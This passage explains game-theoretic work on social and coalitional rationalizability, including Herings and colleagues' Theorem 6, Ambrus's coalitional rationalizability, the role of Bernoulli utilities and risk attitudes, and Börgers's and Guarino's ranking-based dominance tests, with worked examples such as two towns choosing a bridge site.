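The mistake has little effect on the rest of the paper. Herings and colleagues use the elimination procedure from that point on, and both definitions give the same results in Examples 1 to 4.

De Vito also gives a definition based on beliefs alone that does work. It uses infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. Players give every strategy positive probability, but they can consider one strategy infinitely more likely than another. For each earlier list, at every history the list allows, a player must consider each listed strategy that allows the history infinitely more likely than all the unlisted strategies. In the contract example, individual 1 then gives a cancellation infinitesimal probability,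 so exchanging the contract is worth infinitesimally less than 1 to her and fails in every round.

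## Whether a coalition settles on the outcome all its members prefer

Social rationalizability makes predictions about coalitions, but it assumes only that individuals are rational and cautious. If every member of a coalition likes the same outcome best among those the coalition can bring about, one would expect the coalition to choose it. Herings and colleagues call this property coalitional rationality. They accept that a coalition may fail to choose, but only when its members want different outcomes.

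They define the property for an environment in which all individuals together can replace x0 with any of x1 to xN, and nobody has any other move. For every individual i and every k other than 0 and N,

uᵢ(xN) > uᵢ(xk) > uᵢ(x0)

Everyone likes xN best and x0 least, but they may rank the outcomes in between differently. The property holds if xN is the only prediction.

A coalition may miss the outcome all its members prefer when each member decides alone. Suppose two towns can build a bridge together. Their payoffs are (1, 2) at site x1, (2, 1) at x2, (3, 3) at x3, and (0, 0) if there is no bridge (x0). Each town names one site in a sealed letter, and they build only if the letters match. If town 1 expects town 2 to write x1, it should write x1 too, because it would otherwise get nothing. The same goes for town 2, so they may end up at x1 although both prefer x3. Caution doesn't rule this out,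 since a town that is almost certain the other will write x1 still does best by writing x1. The letters may also fail to match, so all four outcomes remain possible.

In the derived game, each town can agree to several sites at once, and this changes the answer.

### Two towns and three sites

The payoffs are those of Example 5 in the 2004 paper. Each town has eight strategies, four of which block x3.

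Adding x3 to any strategy of town 1 that blocks it never lowers town 1's payoff and sometimes raises it. If town 2 blocks x3, the addition changes nothing. If town 2 agrees to x3 but both towns also agree on a site earlier in the ordering, they build at that earlier site with or without the addition. If town 2 agrees to x3 and there is no such earlier site, the towns build at x3, and town 1 gets 3 instead of at most 2. A cautious town gives some probability to the cases where adding x3 helps, so round 1 removes all four strategies that block x3.

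The other four strategies survive. For example, town 1 may think that town 2 is equally likely to agree only to x1, only to x3, or to everything, and that the ordering is x2, x3, x1. Agreeing to x1 and x3 then earns 1, 3 and 3 in the three cases, an average of 7/3. Agreeing only to x3 earns 0, 3 and 3, and agreeing to everything earns 1, 3 and 2, so both average 2. This conjecture isn't cautious, but giving every other possibility a tiny probability would not change which strategy is best.

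In round 2, each town is certain that the other agrees to x3, so agreeing only to x3 guarantees a payoff of 3. A town that also agrees to x1 risks ending up with x1, because the other town may have agreed to it too and the ordering may put x1 first. Only "agree to x3 alone" survives, so the prediction is x3. Round 1 had already excluded the status quo, since both towns then agree to at least one common site, and round 2 excludes the two inferior sites.

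Without caution, the procedure removes no strategies, so all four outcomes remain possible. If town 1 is certain that town 2 will block every site, all eight of town 1's strategies earn 0, so all eight are best responses. Blocking every site is one of them, so town 2 can hold the same conjecture about town 1, in this round and in every later one.

The result doesn't depend on the stricter form of caution that looked doubtful in the contract example. Pearce's alternating version also leaves only x3.

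### Any number of members and moves

Theorem 6 of the 2004 paper extends this to any finite number of individuals and moves. The proof has the same structure as the example:

1. Adding xN to the moves an individual agrees to either leads to xN or changes nothing. Round 1 therefore removes every strategy that blocks xN.
2. Every strategy that agrees to xN survives round 1. To justify one that agrees to m moves, let each of the others be equally likely to agree to just one of those m moves or to everything, with probability 1/(m + 1) for each case. Let the ordering put the blocked moves first, then xN, then the rest. Blocking one of the m moves would waste the case in which the others agree only to that move. Agreeing to an extra move would lead to something worse than xN when the others agree to everything.
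3. In round 2, agreeing only to xN guarantees the best outcome. Agreeing to anything else as well is risky, because step 2 has shown that the others might agree to it too.

Two rounds are enough for a coalition of any size to reach its best outcome, even though a single member can block any move.

The theorem requires the outcomes to be final. Suppose town 1 could take over the bridge at x3 and start charging tolls, leading to x4 with payoffs (4, 0). Because town 1 would do this, a farsighted town 2 would treat a vote for x3 as a vote for x4. Before applying the theorem, an analyst should therefore check that a coalition's favourite outcome would last.

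Settling on a preferred outcome also requires that the members share a favourite. If x3 is unavailable, each town agrees to the site it prefers but may or may not agree to the other. Town 1 may hold out for x2, hoping that town 2 will accept either site, while town 2 holds out for x1, hoping the same of town 1. The elimination then leaves x0, x1 and x2, so the towns may get no bridge, though both prefer either site to none.

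### When a mediator replaces the ordering

In *Social Rationalizability with Mediation*, Herings and colleagues let a mediator pick any move from each possible set of agreed moves, and find that coalitional rationality can fail. They study outcomes that all members rank in the same order. With two members, the best outcome is still the only prediction, but reaching it takes as many rounds of elimination as there are moves.

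Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are worth 1, 2 and 3 to every member. With a mediator, agreeing to x1 and x2 but blocking x3 survives round 1, because a member may believe that the mediator would pick x2 when offered x1 and x2, but x1 when offered all three. If everyone else agrees to everything, also agreeing to x3 would then lower the member's payoff from 2 to 1.

With two members, the strategy of agreeing to x1 and x2 does not survive round 2. By then neither member agrees to x1 alone or to x2 alone. Agreeing to x2 and x3 therefore does at least as well as agreeing to x1 and x2 against every strategy the partner has left, and better against some.

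With three members, the elimination stops after round 1. What matters to one member is the set of moves that both of the others accept, and this set can contain x1 alone even if neither of them accepts only x1. For instance, one may accept x1 and x2 while the other accepts x1 and x3. Herings and colleagues use this to justify blocking x3. Take a member, Ann, who holds these beliefs:

- Bob agrees to x1 and x2 with probability 7/8, and to everything with probability 1/8.
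- Carol agrees to x1 and x3 with probability 7/8, and to everything with probability 1/8.
- The mediator picks x2 if the agreed moves are exactly x1 and x2, and the worst agreed move otherwise.

The last three columns give Ann's payoff from three of her strategies.

| Moves that Bob and Carol both accept | Probability | Ann agrees to x1 and x2 | Ann agrees to everything | Ann agrees only to x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
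| x1 | 49/64 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 7/64 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 7/64 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three | 1/64 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected payoff | | 72/64 | 71/64 | 24/64 |

Blocking x3 is Ann's best choice, and her two remaining strategies give her even less than agreeing to everything. Other conjectures justify each of the other four strategies that survived round 1, so round 2 removes no strategies. Even the status quo remains possible, since Ann may agree only to x1 and x2 while Bob agrees only to x3. The prediction includes all four outcomes, and allowing correlated conjectures can't shrink it.

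### Why the ordering makes the difference

The likely explanation is that the mediator can switch to a worse move when the members add a better one to the agreed set. In the table, agreeing to everything earns Ann less than agreeing to x1 and x2 only in the last row, where adding x3 makes the mediator switch from x2 to x1. If the mediator had to follow an ordering of the moves, this switch would be impossible, and agreeing to everything would earn Ann at least as much as agreeing to x1 and x2. A cautious Ann would strictly prefer agreeing to everything, because some orderings put x3 first.

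The result holds even if the mediator keeps most of their freedom. Of the 24 possible rules for three moves, only four pick x2 from the first two moves and x1 from all three. If the members know that the mediator uses none of these four, adding x3 never makes the outcome worse. Round 1 then removes every strategy that blocks x3, and round 2 leaves only x3, as in Theorem 6. Only six of the other 20 rules correspond to an ordering, so the result fails because of the harmful switch from x2 to x1 when x3 is added, rather than the lack of an ordering in itself.

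The weights in the 2000 version also fit this explanation. Adding x3 to the agreed set makes the expected payoff an average of the old value and 3, which is always an improvement. With equal weights, for example, x1 and x2 together give an expected payoff of 1.5, and all three moves give 2. Herings and colleagues proved coalitional rationality for that version as well.

The counterexample requires Ann to hold the strange belief that the mediator will probably choose the better of two moves but the worst of three, although every member ranks the moves the same way. The theory allows this belief because the mediator has no interests of its own. A mediator known to care about even one of the members would always pick x3 when it was available, which would remove the problem. The counterexample proves that individual rationality doesn't guarantee a sensible group choice under every procedure,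 but it gives little reason to expect real committees to fail in this way.

### Assuming that groups look after their common interest

*Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) instead builds the group's interest into the theory. Players choose simultaneously and in secret, and they can't make binding agreements. But the members of a coalition all avoid certain strategies if doing so together is in their mutual interest. Nobody has to propose this, because the players can work it out from the payoffs.

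Ambrus calls a coalition's implicit agreement to avoid certain strategies a supported restriction if it passes a test for every member. The test compares two kinds of conjecture that a member might hold about the other players. Under the first, a strategy that the agreement rules out would be a best response. Under the second, the other members keep to the agreement. The member must always expect strictly more under the second kind, for any fixed belief about what outsiders will do. The analyst applies all supported restrictions, looks for new ones among the remaining strategies, and repeats this until there are none. The order of the restrictions doesn't affect the result, and some strategies always remain. For a coalition of one, the test amounts to removing strategies that are never a best response.

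With the sealed letters, this solves the towns' problem immediately. A town that trusts the agreement to write x3 expects 3, while a town that wants to write anything else expects at most 2. In the derived game, the same reasoning shows only that both towns will agree to x3. It doesn't rule out that they also agree to x1, because a town that is certain the other agrees only to x3 loses nothing by also agreeing to x1. The towns may therefore still end up at x1, unless we also assume that they are cautious.

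Ambrus's approach also works when taking part lowers a player's payoff, whereas assuming caution does not. In one of his examples, three voters can each stay at home or vote for A or B, and voting lowers a voter's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1. An alternative replaces the status quo, S, if at least two people vote for it.

| Outcome | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
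| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Voter 3 would never pay to vote for A. Voters 1 and 2 can therefore each get 2 minus the cost if both vote for A, and at most 1 if they do anything else. They vote for A, and voter 3 stays at home. Individual reasoning alone, even with caution, excludes none of the three outcomes. For example, if all the voters expect the others to stay at home, voting would waste money, so nobody votes and S remains.

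But when a smaller group pursues its own interest, everyone may lose, including that group. The payoffs below illustrate this with the same structure as an example by Ambrus. Two growers decide what to deliver, and a buyer chooses between an open contract and a strict one. The buyer's payoff is listed last, and everyone gets 0 if the growers' deliveries don't match.

| Both growers deliver | Open contract | Strict contract |
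|---|---|---|
| Good produce | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cheap produce | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Whichever contract the buyer chooses, the growers do best if both deliver cheap produce. The buyer foresees this and chooses the strict contract, so everyone gets a payoff of 1, although everyone would get 2 from good produce under an open contract. If the players reasoned individually, the better outcome would remain possible, because no player can gain by being the only one to deviate from it.

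*Theories of coalitional rationality* (Ambrus 2009) describes the underlying assumption as common certainty that every coalition is rational, in addition to the rationality of individuals. This assumption is about groups, whereas Theorem 6 derives the group's choice from what individuals do.

### Which result to use

Theorem 6 is the one to rely on if members can agree to several options without penalty and a fixed priority decides between them. The best outcome is equally secure if a lottery chooses among the agreed options. If nobody knows how a mediator will choose, the best outcome is still secure for two members who rank all the options alike. For three or more, the analyst should check whether adding a better option could make the mediator switch to a worse one.

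If members can name only one option, or if the act of agreeing lowers their payoffs, neither version of social rationalizability guarantees the best outcome. Predicting it then requires an assumption like Ambrus's, which is easier to defend if the members can talk beforehand. Ambrus suggests that talking can help create the necessary trust. The same assumption also works in the mediator's case, because if all three members trust each other to agree to x3, cautious individuals will agree to nothing else.

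## When rankings are not enough and Bernoulli utilities decide the answer

The two towns settle on x3 because both like it best, whether it is worth 3 to them or 300. Theories of farsighted coalitions often use only such rankings. Under the definitions that Chwe gave in 1994 and Xue in 1998, changing the payoffs without changing anyone's ranking of the outcomes leaves the stable outcomes the same. Strong rationalizability compares expected payoffs, so it needs Bernoulli utilities. It also assumes that these utilities are common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on.

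Changing a player's Bernoulli utilities can change what she would do without changing the prediction. If Ann's utility from Bach with Bob is 10 instead of 3, she needs less confidence that Bob will choose Bach before she goes in, but the procedure still removes the same strategies in the same rounds. The procedure allows every conjecture that earlier rounds have not excluded, so a different conjecture can often offset a different utility.

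The same is true of the mediator example, in which Ann blocked x3 although all three members liked it best. She conjectured that Bob and Carol would each agree to everything with probability 1/8. If x3 were worth 100 to her instead of 3, this conjecture would no longer justify blocking it, but one with a probability of 1/1000 would.

### An example in which the numbers matter

Sometimes no conjecture can make up for the change. One example is Guarino's game with top, middle and bottom, which showed why the dominance test has to include mixed strategies. In the table below, Ann's payoff comes first, and bottom is worth either 1 or 2 to her.

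| Ann's plan | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| In, then top | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| In, then middle | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| In, then bottom | 1 or 2, 0 | 1 or 2, 1 |

Ann's ranking is the same in both versions. She likes the endings that pay 3 best, then bottom, then the endings that pay 0.

If bottom is worth 1, it fails in round 1 as before, because tossing a coin between top and middle is worth 1.5. If bottom is worth 2, no mixture of top and middle beats it against both left and right. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will choose left with probability q. Top gives her an expected utility of 3q and middle gives her 3(1 − q), so bottom is her best choice when q is between one third and two thirds.

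Once bottom survives, Bob can justify both of his strategies. Left earns him 1 more than right if Ann chooses top or middle, and 1 less if she chooses bottom. He should choose right if he thinks bottom is more likely than not. Ann can then expect either left or right, so top and middle survive as well.

| Round | Bottom is worth 1 | Bottom is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removes out and bottom | Removes out |
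| 2 | Removes right | Removes nothing |
| 3 | Removes middle | |
| What can happen | Top with left | Any of the six combinations after Ann goes in |

The threshold is 1.5. Bob's own attitude to risk does not matter, because he prefers left against top and middle, and right against bottom, whatever numbers represent his ranking.

Raising the value of bottom from 1 to 2 makes Ann more risk-averse, since she now prefers bottom to an even chance of her best and worst payoffs. The example fits a general pattern that Weinstein (2016) found in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*. In simultaneous-move games with fixed rankings, the set of rationalizable strategies grows as players become more risk-averse and shrinks as they become less so.

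*The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) identifies exactly which changes in payoffs can never make an undominated option dominated, whatever the decision problem. Apart from some degenerate changes that make payoffs constant, these are the changes that never reverse a person's preferences or reduce their risk aversion in any situation, which for Ann means any choice by Bob. If the test for dominance uses only pure strategies, the changes may reduce risk aversion.

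Neither result carries over directly to strong rationalizability in dynamic games, because players there can also use a surviving strategy to explain a surprising move. Suppose Ann can either gamble or go in, and the only sensible reason for going in is to avoid the gamble. If Bob knows that she is risk-averse, he has to explain her going in by a plan that makes sense for a risk-averse person, and this may leave him with only one good reply. If he knows that she likes to gamble, no rational plan explains her move, so he can believe anything and may keep several replies. Making Ann more risk-averse can therefore leave Bob with fewer strategies.

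### What Ann and Bob have to know

Suppose "bottom" really is worth 1 to Ann. This fact alone eliminates only "out" and "bottom". Each other elimination needs a further assumption about what one player knows about the other.

| What the players know | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Bob knows only Ann's ranking, and Ann knows this | Top or middle, with left or right |
| Bob also knows that bottom is worth 1 to her, but she thinks he may not know | Top or middle, with left |
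| Ann knows that he knows | Top with left |

If Bob knows only Ann's ranking, he may think that bottom is worth 2 to her and that she will choose it, so he may choose right. If he knows its true value to her, he chooses left, but Ann may still choose middle, mistakenly hoping that he will choose right. The single prediction of top with left therefore requires Bob to know Ann's attitude to risk and Ann to know that he does. A game that takes more rounds to solve can require a longer chain of such knowledge.

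This is a lot to assume about negotiators. A country may have a good idea of how its neighbour ranks three possible treaties, because governments talk about what they want. It is much less likely to know whether the neighbour would prefer the middle treaty to an even chance of the best and the worst, and even less likely to know whether the neighbour is aware that it knows this.

Battigalli pointed out in 1997 that attitudes to risk should play no role in games with perfect information and no relevant ties, so nobody needs to know the players' Bernoulli utilities in these games. But derived games seldom belong to this class, so the analyst has to check them case by case.

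### Attitudes to risk in social environments

Herings and colleagues assign everyone in their five examples a Bernoulli utility. Their predictions don't depend on these utilities, because for each strategy eliminated, a single pure strategy does at least as well in every case still possible and better in at least one.

| Example | Removed strategy | Pure strategy that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything except agreeing only to x2 | Agreeing only to x2 |
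| 2, round 1 | Individual 2 stops at x1 | Individual 2 moves on |
| 2, round 2 | Individual 1 leaves x0 | Individual 1 stays |
| 3 | Blocking one's own move | Agreeing to it |
| 4 | Agreeing to one's own move | Blocking it |
| 5, round 1 | Any strategy that blocks x3 | The same strategy with x3 added |
| 5, round 2 | Agreeing to x3 and to something else | Agreeing only to x3 |

A cautious individual gives some probability to the cases in which the better strategy yields a higher payoff. That strategy therefore has a higher expected payoff under any utilities that rank the outcomes the same way, so these eliminations depend only on rankings.

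The analyst also has to check the strategies that survive, because a mixture of other strategies might beat one of them for a player who is fonder of risk. This matters most in Example 5, because round 2 works only if the other town might still agree to an inferior site. Agreeing to x1 and x3 survived because, under one conjecture, it earned more on average than its two closest rivals. Its survival doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, because it did at least as well as either rival in each of the three cases that the conjecture allowed. The proof of Theorem 6 also compares strategies case by case, so a coalition of any size settles on its shared favourite whatever its members' attitudes to risk.

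In Guarino's game, the choice that is best against left is the worst against right. In a derived game, an individual who agrees to several moves at once often avoids this kind of conflict.

Neither Herings and colleagues nor Guarino give a derived game whose prediction changes with attitudes to risk. One can arise, however, under the rules of the 2022 version, in which people see only the moves that are carried out. Take an investor, a founder and a regulator:

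1. The investor either keeps some savings or gives them to the founder.
2. The founder either holds the money in reserve or starts project A or project B.
3. If a project starts, the investor either stops or pays for its second phase.
4. If the investor pays, the regulator, who has no stake in the matter, either grants a licence or doesn't.

| How it ends | Founder's payoff | Investor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
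| The investor keeps the savings | 0 | 2 |
| The founder holds the money in reserve | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| A project starts and the investor stops | 0 | 1 |
| The investor pays, but there is no licence | 3 | 0 |
| The investor pays and there is a licence | 3 | 3 |

An investor who gives the money away but plans to stop both projects can get at most 1, less than the 2 from keeping the savings, so round 1 removes this plan. The plan to pay only for A survives because it makes sense if the investor expects the founder to choose A and the regulator to license A but not B. Plans to pay only for B, or for both, survive for similar reasons.

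When the money arrives, the founder can therefore infer that the investor will pay for at least one of the projects, but not which one. She must then give at least one project a chance of one half or more of being backed, so that project is worth at least 1.5 to her in expectation. If holding the money is worth 1, round 2 removes holding it. If holding it is worth 2, the choice survives, because she may think the investor is about equally likely to back only A or only B. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but the money can end up in reserve only in the second.

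The 2004 rules prevent this because everyone also sees the dummy player's ordering. The investor could plan to pay only if A comes first in the ordering, while the founder believes that B will come first. She then expects the investor to stop whichever project she chooses, so holding the money survives even if it is worth only 1. It remains an open question whether some other environment makes attitudes to risk decisive under the 2004 rules.

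### Small disagreements about payoffs

People may also be wrong about each other's payoffs and stay wrong whatever happens. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) introduces this problem with a naval battle. In 1597 the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin faced more than 120 Japanese warships with 13 of his own in a strait where the current abruptly reverses. The Japanese commanders didn't know about the current. They could have wondered why such a skilled opponent was willing to fight at those odds, but they attacked, and lost 30 ships when the current turned.

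In the paper's main example, Ann first chooses whether to stop or continue. If she continues, Bob faces the same choice, and if he continues too, Ann chooses again. Stopping on her first turn gives Ann a payoff of 2. She can also get 2 by continuing, but no more, and only if Bob continues and she then stops. Bob does better to stop if he expects Ann to stop on her second turn, and to continue if he expects her to continue.

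If these payoffs are common knowledge, strong rationalizability predicts that Ann stops at once. Continuing could be rational for her if she expected Bob to continue, so Bob must still believe that she is rational if she does. He then expects her to stop on her second turn, so he stops first, which leaves her with less than 2.

Now suppose Bob is convinced that stopping at once pays Ann 2.01, and that everyone agrees on this. Ann knows that it pays her 1.99, and she also knows what Bob thinks. If she continues, Bob sees her give up 2.01 for at most 2, which he can't explain as rational. He may now expect anything from her, so he may continue. That gives Ann a reason to take the chance, since she would get 2 instead of 1.99. Three outcomes are now possible:

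- Ann stops at once.
- Ann continues and Bob stops.
- Both continue and Ann stops on her second turn.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that this happens however small the disagreement is. Under backward rationalizability, which lets Bob treat the surprise as a mistake, Ann stops at once with or without the disagreement. They conclude that predictions based on forward induction are fragile, while those based on backward induction are robust.

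The example relies on a tie between Ann's payoff from stopping and the most she can get by continuing. If stopping gave her about 1.9, a disagreement of 0.01 in either direction would not matter, because Bob could still explain why she continued. But an analyst can't dismiss ties in a social environment, where people are often indifferent between outcomes.

Bob also has to keep ruling out the possibility that stopping paid Ann 1.99. If he had considered it possible, he would have inferred from her move that it was true. He would then have expected her to stop on her second turn, and the original prediction would have held.

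Allowing for every possible payoff doesn't help either. Suppose that for any plan Ann could follow, Bob can imagine payoffs that would make it her best plan. Every move then has a rational explanation, so he learns nothing from a surprising move about what she will do next. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that strong rationalizability then excludes no more than a version of ordinary rationalizability does. Forward induction works best when players consider enough payoffs possible to explain the moves they see, but not so many that they could explain any move.

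The paper also shows that if the players agree about which payoffs are possible, a small mistake about the probabilities they initially assign to those payoffs does not add predictions that strong rationalizability had excluded.

Rankings would not solve the problem in this example because Bob is wrong about Ann's ranking. He thinks she prefers stopping at once to the best result of continuing, but she has the opposite preference. An analyst who replaces Bernoulli utilities with rankings no longer has to assume that attitudes to risk are common knowledge, but still has to assume that the rankings are. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin quote the economist Robert Wilson on why such assumptions are worth dropping one at a time: "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

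### Where the numbers could come from

Someone who prefers rankings still needs utilities, because a ranking doesn't determine Ann's best choice when she is unsure what Bob will do. Guarino's approach also assumes that each player has a Bernoulli utility, but not that the analyst and the other players know it. Predicting one outcome instead of six is justified only if their knowledge of the utilities is reliable enough.

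Researchers can measure a person's attitude to risk by offering them lotteries. Guarino doubts that the results carry over to games, where people may also care about what happens to the other players. For example, a fishing country might accept a 10 percent chance that bad weather will reduce its catch, but not a 10 percent chance that its neighbour will cheat and cause the same loss.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, derive a player's utilities from choices within the game itself. They start with how she would rank her own strategies for each set of probabilities she might assign to what the others do. If these rankings meet certain conditions, a single table represents them all, with one number for each combination of strategies. The numbers are almost unique, and they include any psychological or social effects of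 playing this game.

In Guarino's game, the analyst could ask Ann to choose between only top and bottom, and find the probability of left at which she switches. That probability is the utility of bottom on a scale where her worst result is zero and her best is one. If she switches at one third, for example, bottom is worth a third as much as her best result.

This approach fits the derived game less well than it fits Ann's choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler let the value of an outcome depend on what the others did. In a social environment only the outcome counts, so if being cheated is worse than being unlucky, the analyst has to list them as separate outcomes, even if the catch is the same.

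The analyst often needs much less than a full set of utilities. For Ann, it is enough to know whether she prefers bottom or an even chance of her best and worst results. If she prefers the gamble, and this is common knowledge, the prediction is top with left. If she prefers bottom, or if nobody else knows which she prefers, Bob can justify choosing right, and there is no longer a single prediction.

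## Solving the game from rankings alone

An analyst who knows how Ann ranks outcomes, but not how she feels about gambles, can still remove the strategies that would be mistakes under every Bernoulli utility that fits her ranking. *Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers, 1993) introduced a test for this that compares only pure strategies and uses only rankings.

### B-dominance

Börgers's test uses a list of remaining strategies for each player. A pure strategy weakly dominates another on a set Q of the other players' listed strategies if it does at least as well against everything in Q and better against something in Q. A strategy fails the test, and is called B-dominated, if for every nonempty Q some listed pure strategy of the same player weakly dominates it on Q. The dominating strategy may differ from one Q to another.

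For example, Bob hides a coin in one hand, and Ann can guess which hand or decline to guess. Guessing is free, and she wins a prize if she is right. The payoff numbers show only how she ranks the outcomes.

| Ann's choice | Coin on the left | Coin on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Guess left | 1 | 0 |
| Guess right | 0 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

If Q contains only "left", guessing left is better than declining, and if it contains only "right", guessing right is better. If Q contains both, guessing left is never worse than declining and is sometimes better. Declining therefore fails for all three possible sets, although neither guess strictly dominates it. Declining is a mistake whatever Ann believes, because guessing left is better if she gives the left hand any chance at all, and guessing right is better if she is certain of the right hand.

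If Ann could only guess left or decline, declining would survive B-dominance. Guessing left would still weakly dominate declining, but the two choices are equally good for her if the coin is on the right, so she loses nothing by declining if she is certain that it is there. B-dominance therefore removes more strategies than strict dominance by pure strategies and fewer than weak dominance.

With ten strategies for the others there are 1,023 sets, but the analyst doesn't have to go through them all:

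1. Let Q contain all the others' listed strategies.
2. Look for a pure strategy that weakly dominates the tested strategy on Q. If there is none, the tested strategy passes.
3. If there is one, delete from Q everything against which it does strictly better. It also weakly dominates the tested strategy on any subset of Q that includes a deleted item, so the analyst can ignore those subsets.
4. Go back to step 2 with the smaller Q. If nothing is left in Q, the tested strategy fails.

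Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) note in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* that when all payoffs are distinct, B-dominance is the same as ordinary dominance by a pure strategy. This rarely helps with a derived game, where an individual's decisions often lead to equal payoffs because someone else blocks the move.

### Testing at every history

Guarino extends Börgers's test to dynamic games. A strategy is conditionally B-dominated if it fails the test at some information set that can be reached when the player uses that strategy and the others use their remaining strategies. At that information set, the test uses only the remaining strategies that can lead there.

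In the entry game, for example, the incumbent's plan to fight passes the test at the start but fails it after entry.

Iterative conditional B-dominance removes every failing strategy of every player in each round, and stops when a round removes nothing. A strategy that no pure strategy weakly dominates in the payoff table passes at every information set, so the analyst can check the table first and test only the other strategies.

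Solving the concert game still takes three rounds, because each strategy that strong rationalizability removes is strictly dominated by a pure strategy. Ann still goes in and both still choose Bach, and reaching this result doesn't require knowing her attitude to risk.

An equivalent procedure, which Guarino calls ordinal strong rationalizability, is based on beliefs. It keeps a strategy if that strategy is a sequential best response under some Bernoulli utility that fits the player's ranking and some conditional probability system. As in strong rationalizability, the player must believe that the others are using their remaining strategies at every point in the game those strategies can reach.

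### The utilities behind the surviving strategies

Guarino's main theorem is that these two tests keep the same strategies. One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a strategy fails the dominance test at some information set, and take any conjecture the player might hold there. Let Q be the set of opponents' strategies to which this conjecture gives positive probability. Some pure strategy is never worse than the failing one against strategies in Q and is better against at least one, so it has a higher expected utility under the conjecture, whatever numbers represent the player's ranking.

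For the other half, we take any strategy that passes and find a utility and a conjecture that justify it. Suppose Ann has three plans and the five possible results are numbered from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Ann's plan | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 |

No plan weakly dominates another, so all three pass. But the moderate plan may never be Ann's best choice. If the five results have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, for example, some mixture of the other two plans gives her a higher expected utility whatever Bob does.

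Now let the utilities be 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15, so that each improvement is worth half as much as the one before. If Ann thinks Bob will choose left with probability 0.8, the moderate plan has an expected utility of 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 8 = 12.8, while the bold and safe plans each have 12. She prefers the moderate plan to the bold one because she is very averse to the worst result, and to the safe one because she thinks the moderate plan is unlikely to do badly.

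This works in general. If the others have n strategies, with n at least 2, let each improvement be worth 1/n of the one before. For a strategy that passes on some set Q, give each item in Q a probability proportional to nʳ, where r is the rank, counting from the worst, of the result the strategy gives against that item. Any rival strategy that does worse against some item in Q then loses more there than it can gain against all the other items together. In the example, n is 2, so the weights are 2³ = 8 for left and 2¹ = 2 for right, which gives the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

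The construction also deals with a problem in Guarino's proof. Guarino takes a suitable set Q from each information set, combines them, and has the player consider everything in the combined set possible from the start. But some strategies are best only for a player who is initially certain that a particular history won't occur and changes her mind if it does. The theorem still holds in such cases. With the utilities just described, a strategy that passes at an information set is a best response to some conjecture there. The argument behind the dominance shortcut then combines these conjectures into one conditional probability system.

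Guarino shows that a strategy survives a round exactly when it would survive the ordinary test, with mixed strategies, for at least one utility that fits the ranking. Guarino also shows that one utility per player works for every strategy, information set and round, because its construction depends only on n. With these utilities, strong rationalizability removes the same strategies in the same rounds as the procedure based on rankings.

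Guarino derives this last result from work by Gafarov and Salcedo. *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion* (Gafarov and Salcedo, 2014), an early version of that work, shows that for any rankings there are utilities for which ordinary rationalizability coincides with repeated dominance by pure strategies. These are the utilities of very risk-averse people, which fits Weinstein's finding that the set of rationalizable strategies grows with risk aversion until it reaches an upper limit.

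### How knowing the utilities changes the answer

Guarino also compares the two tests over a single round. If both start from the same lists, the ordinary test removes at least as much as the rankings test, whatever utilities the analyst gives the players. But the final lists can be longer when the utilities are known than when only the rankings are, because a player who can't explain a surprising move may keep more replies to it.

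An extension of the coin game shows this. A correct guess is now worth 3 to Ann and a wrong one 0. If she declines, she and Bob simultaneously choose between the two concerts. Bach is worth 1 to her and Stravinsky 0, whatever Bob does. Bob only wants to be at the same concert as Ann and doesn't care whether she finds the coin.

If the players know only each other's rankings, Ann's plan to decline and then choose Bach survives, since a cautious person might prefer a sure 1 to a guess. Bob therefore expects Bach if she declines, and the procedure removes his plan to choose Stravinsky. If instead everyone knows that these numbers are Ann's Bernoulli utilities, guessing at random gives her an expected utility of 1.5, so round 1 removes every plan that begins with declining. If she declines anyway, Bob can believe anything, and both of his replies survive.

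Knowing the utilities can add strategies in this way, but not outcomes. A strategy that fails the ranking-based test also fails the ordinary test under any utilities that fit the rankings. An analyst who knows the utilities could run the ranking-based procedure to its end and then continue with the ordinary test. This is a slower order of elimination, and Chen and Micali proved that the order doesn't affect the predicted outcomes. So the ranking-based prediction contains every outcome that strong rationalizability allows under any such utilities.

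### Who doesn't know the attitudes to risk?

There are two reasons to work from rankings. The players may know each other's attitudes to risk while the analyst does not, or the players themselves may not know each other's attitudes.

Guarino mostly takes the point of view of an observer, such as an experimenter. The experimenter can ask people to write down complete plans for a game and check whether these are consistent with forward induction, without measuring anyone's attitude to risk. The ranking-based procedure gives this observer the right set of possible outcomes, but it may leave out some replies to moves that nobody makes. In the coin game, for example, it leaves out Bob's choice of Stravinsky, which is possible if he knows that Ann likes to gamble.

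Alon and colleagues describe Börgers's approach as assuming that only the players' rankings are common knowledge. On this reading, the procedure also gives the right replies. Bob has to allow for the possibility that Ann dislikes risk, so he can explain her declining to guess as rational.

The distinction also matters if the analyst later learns the players' utilities. If the players knew them all along, the analyst can solve the game again with ordinary strong rationalizability. If the players don't know them, the analyst can remove only the strategies that a player with those utilities would never choose.

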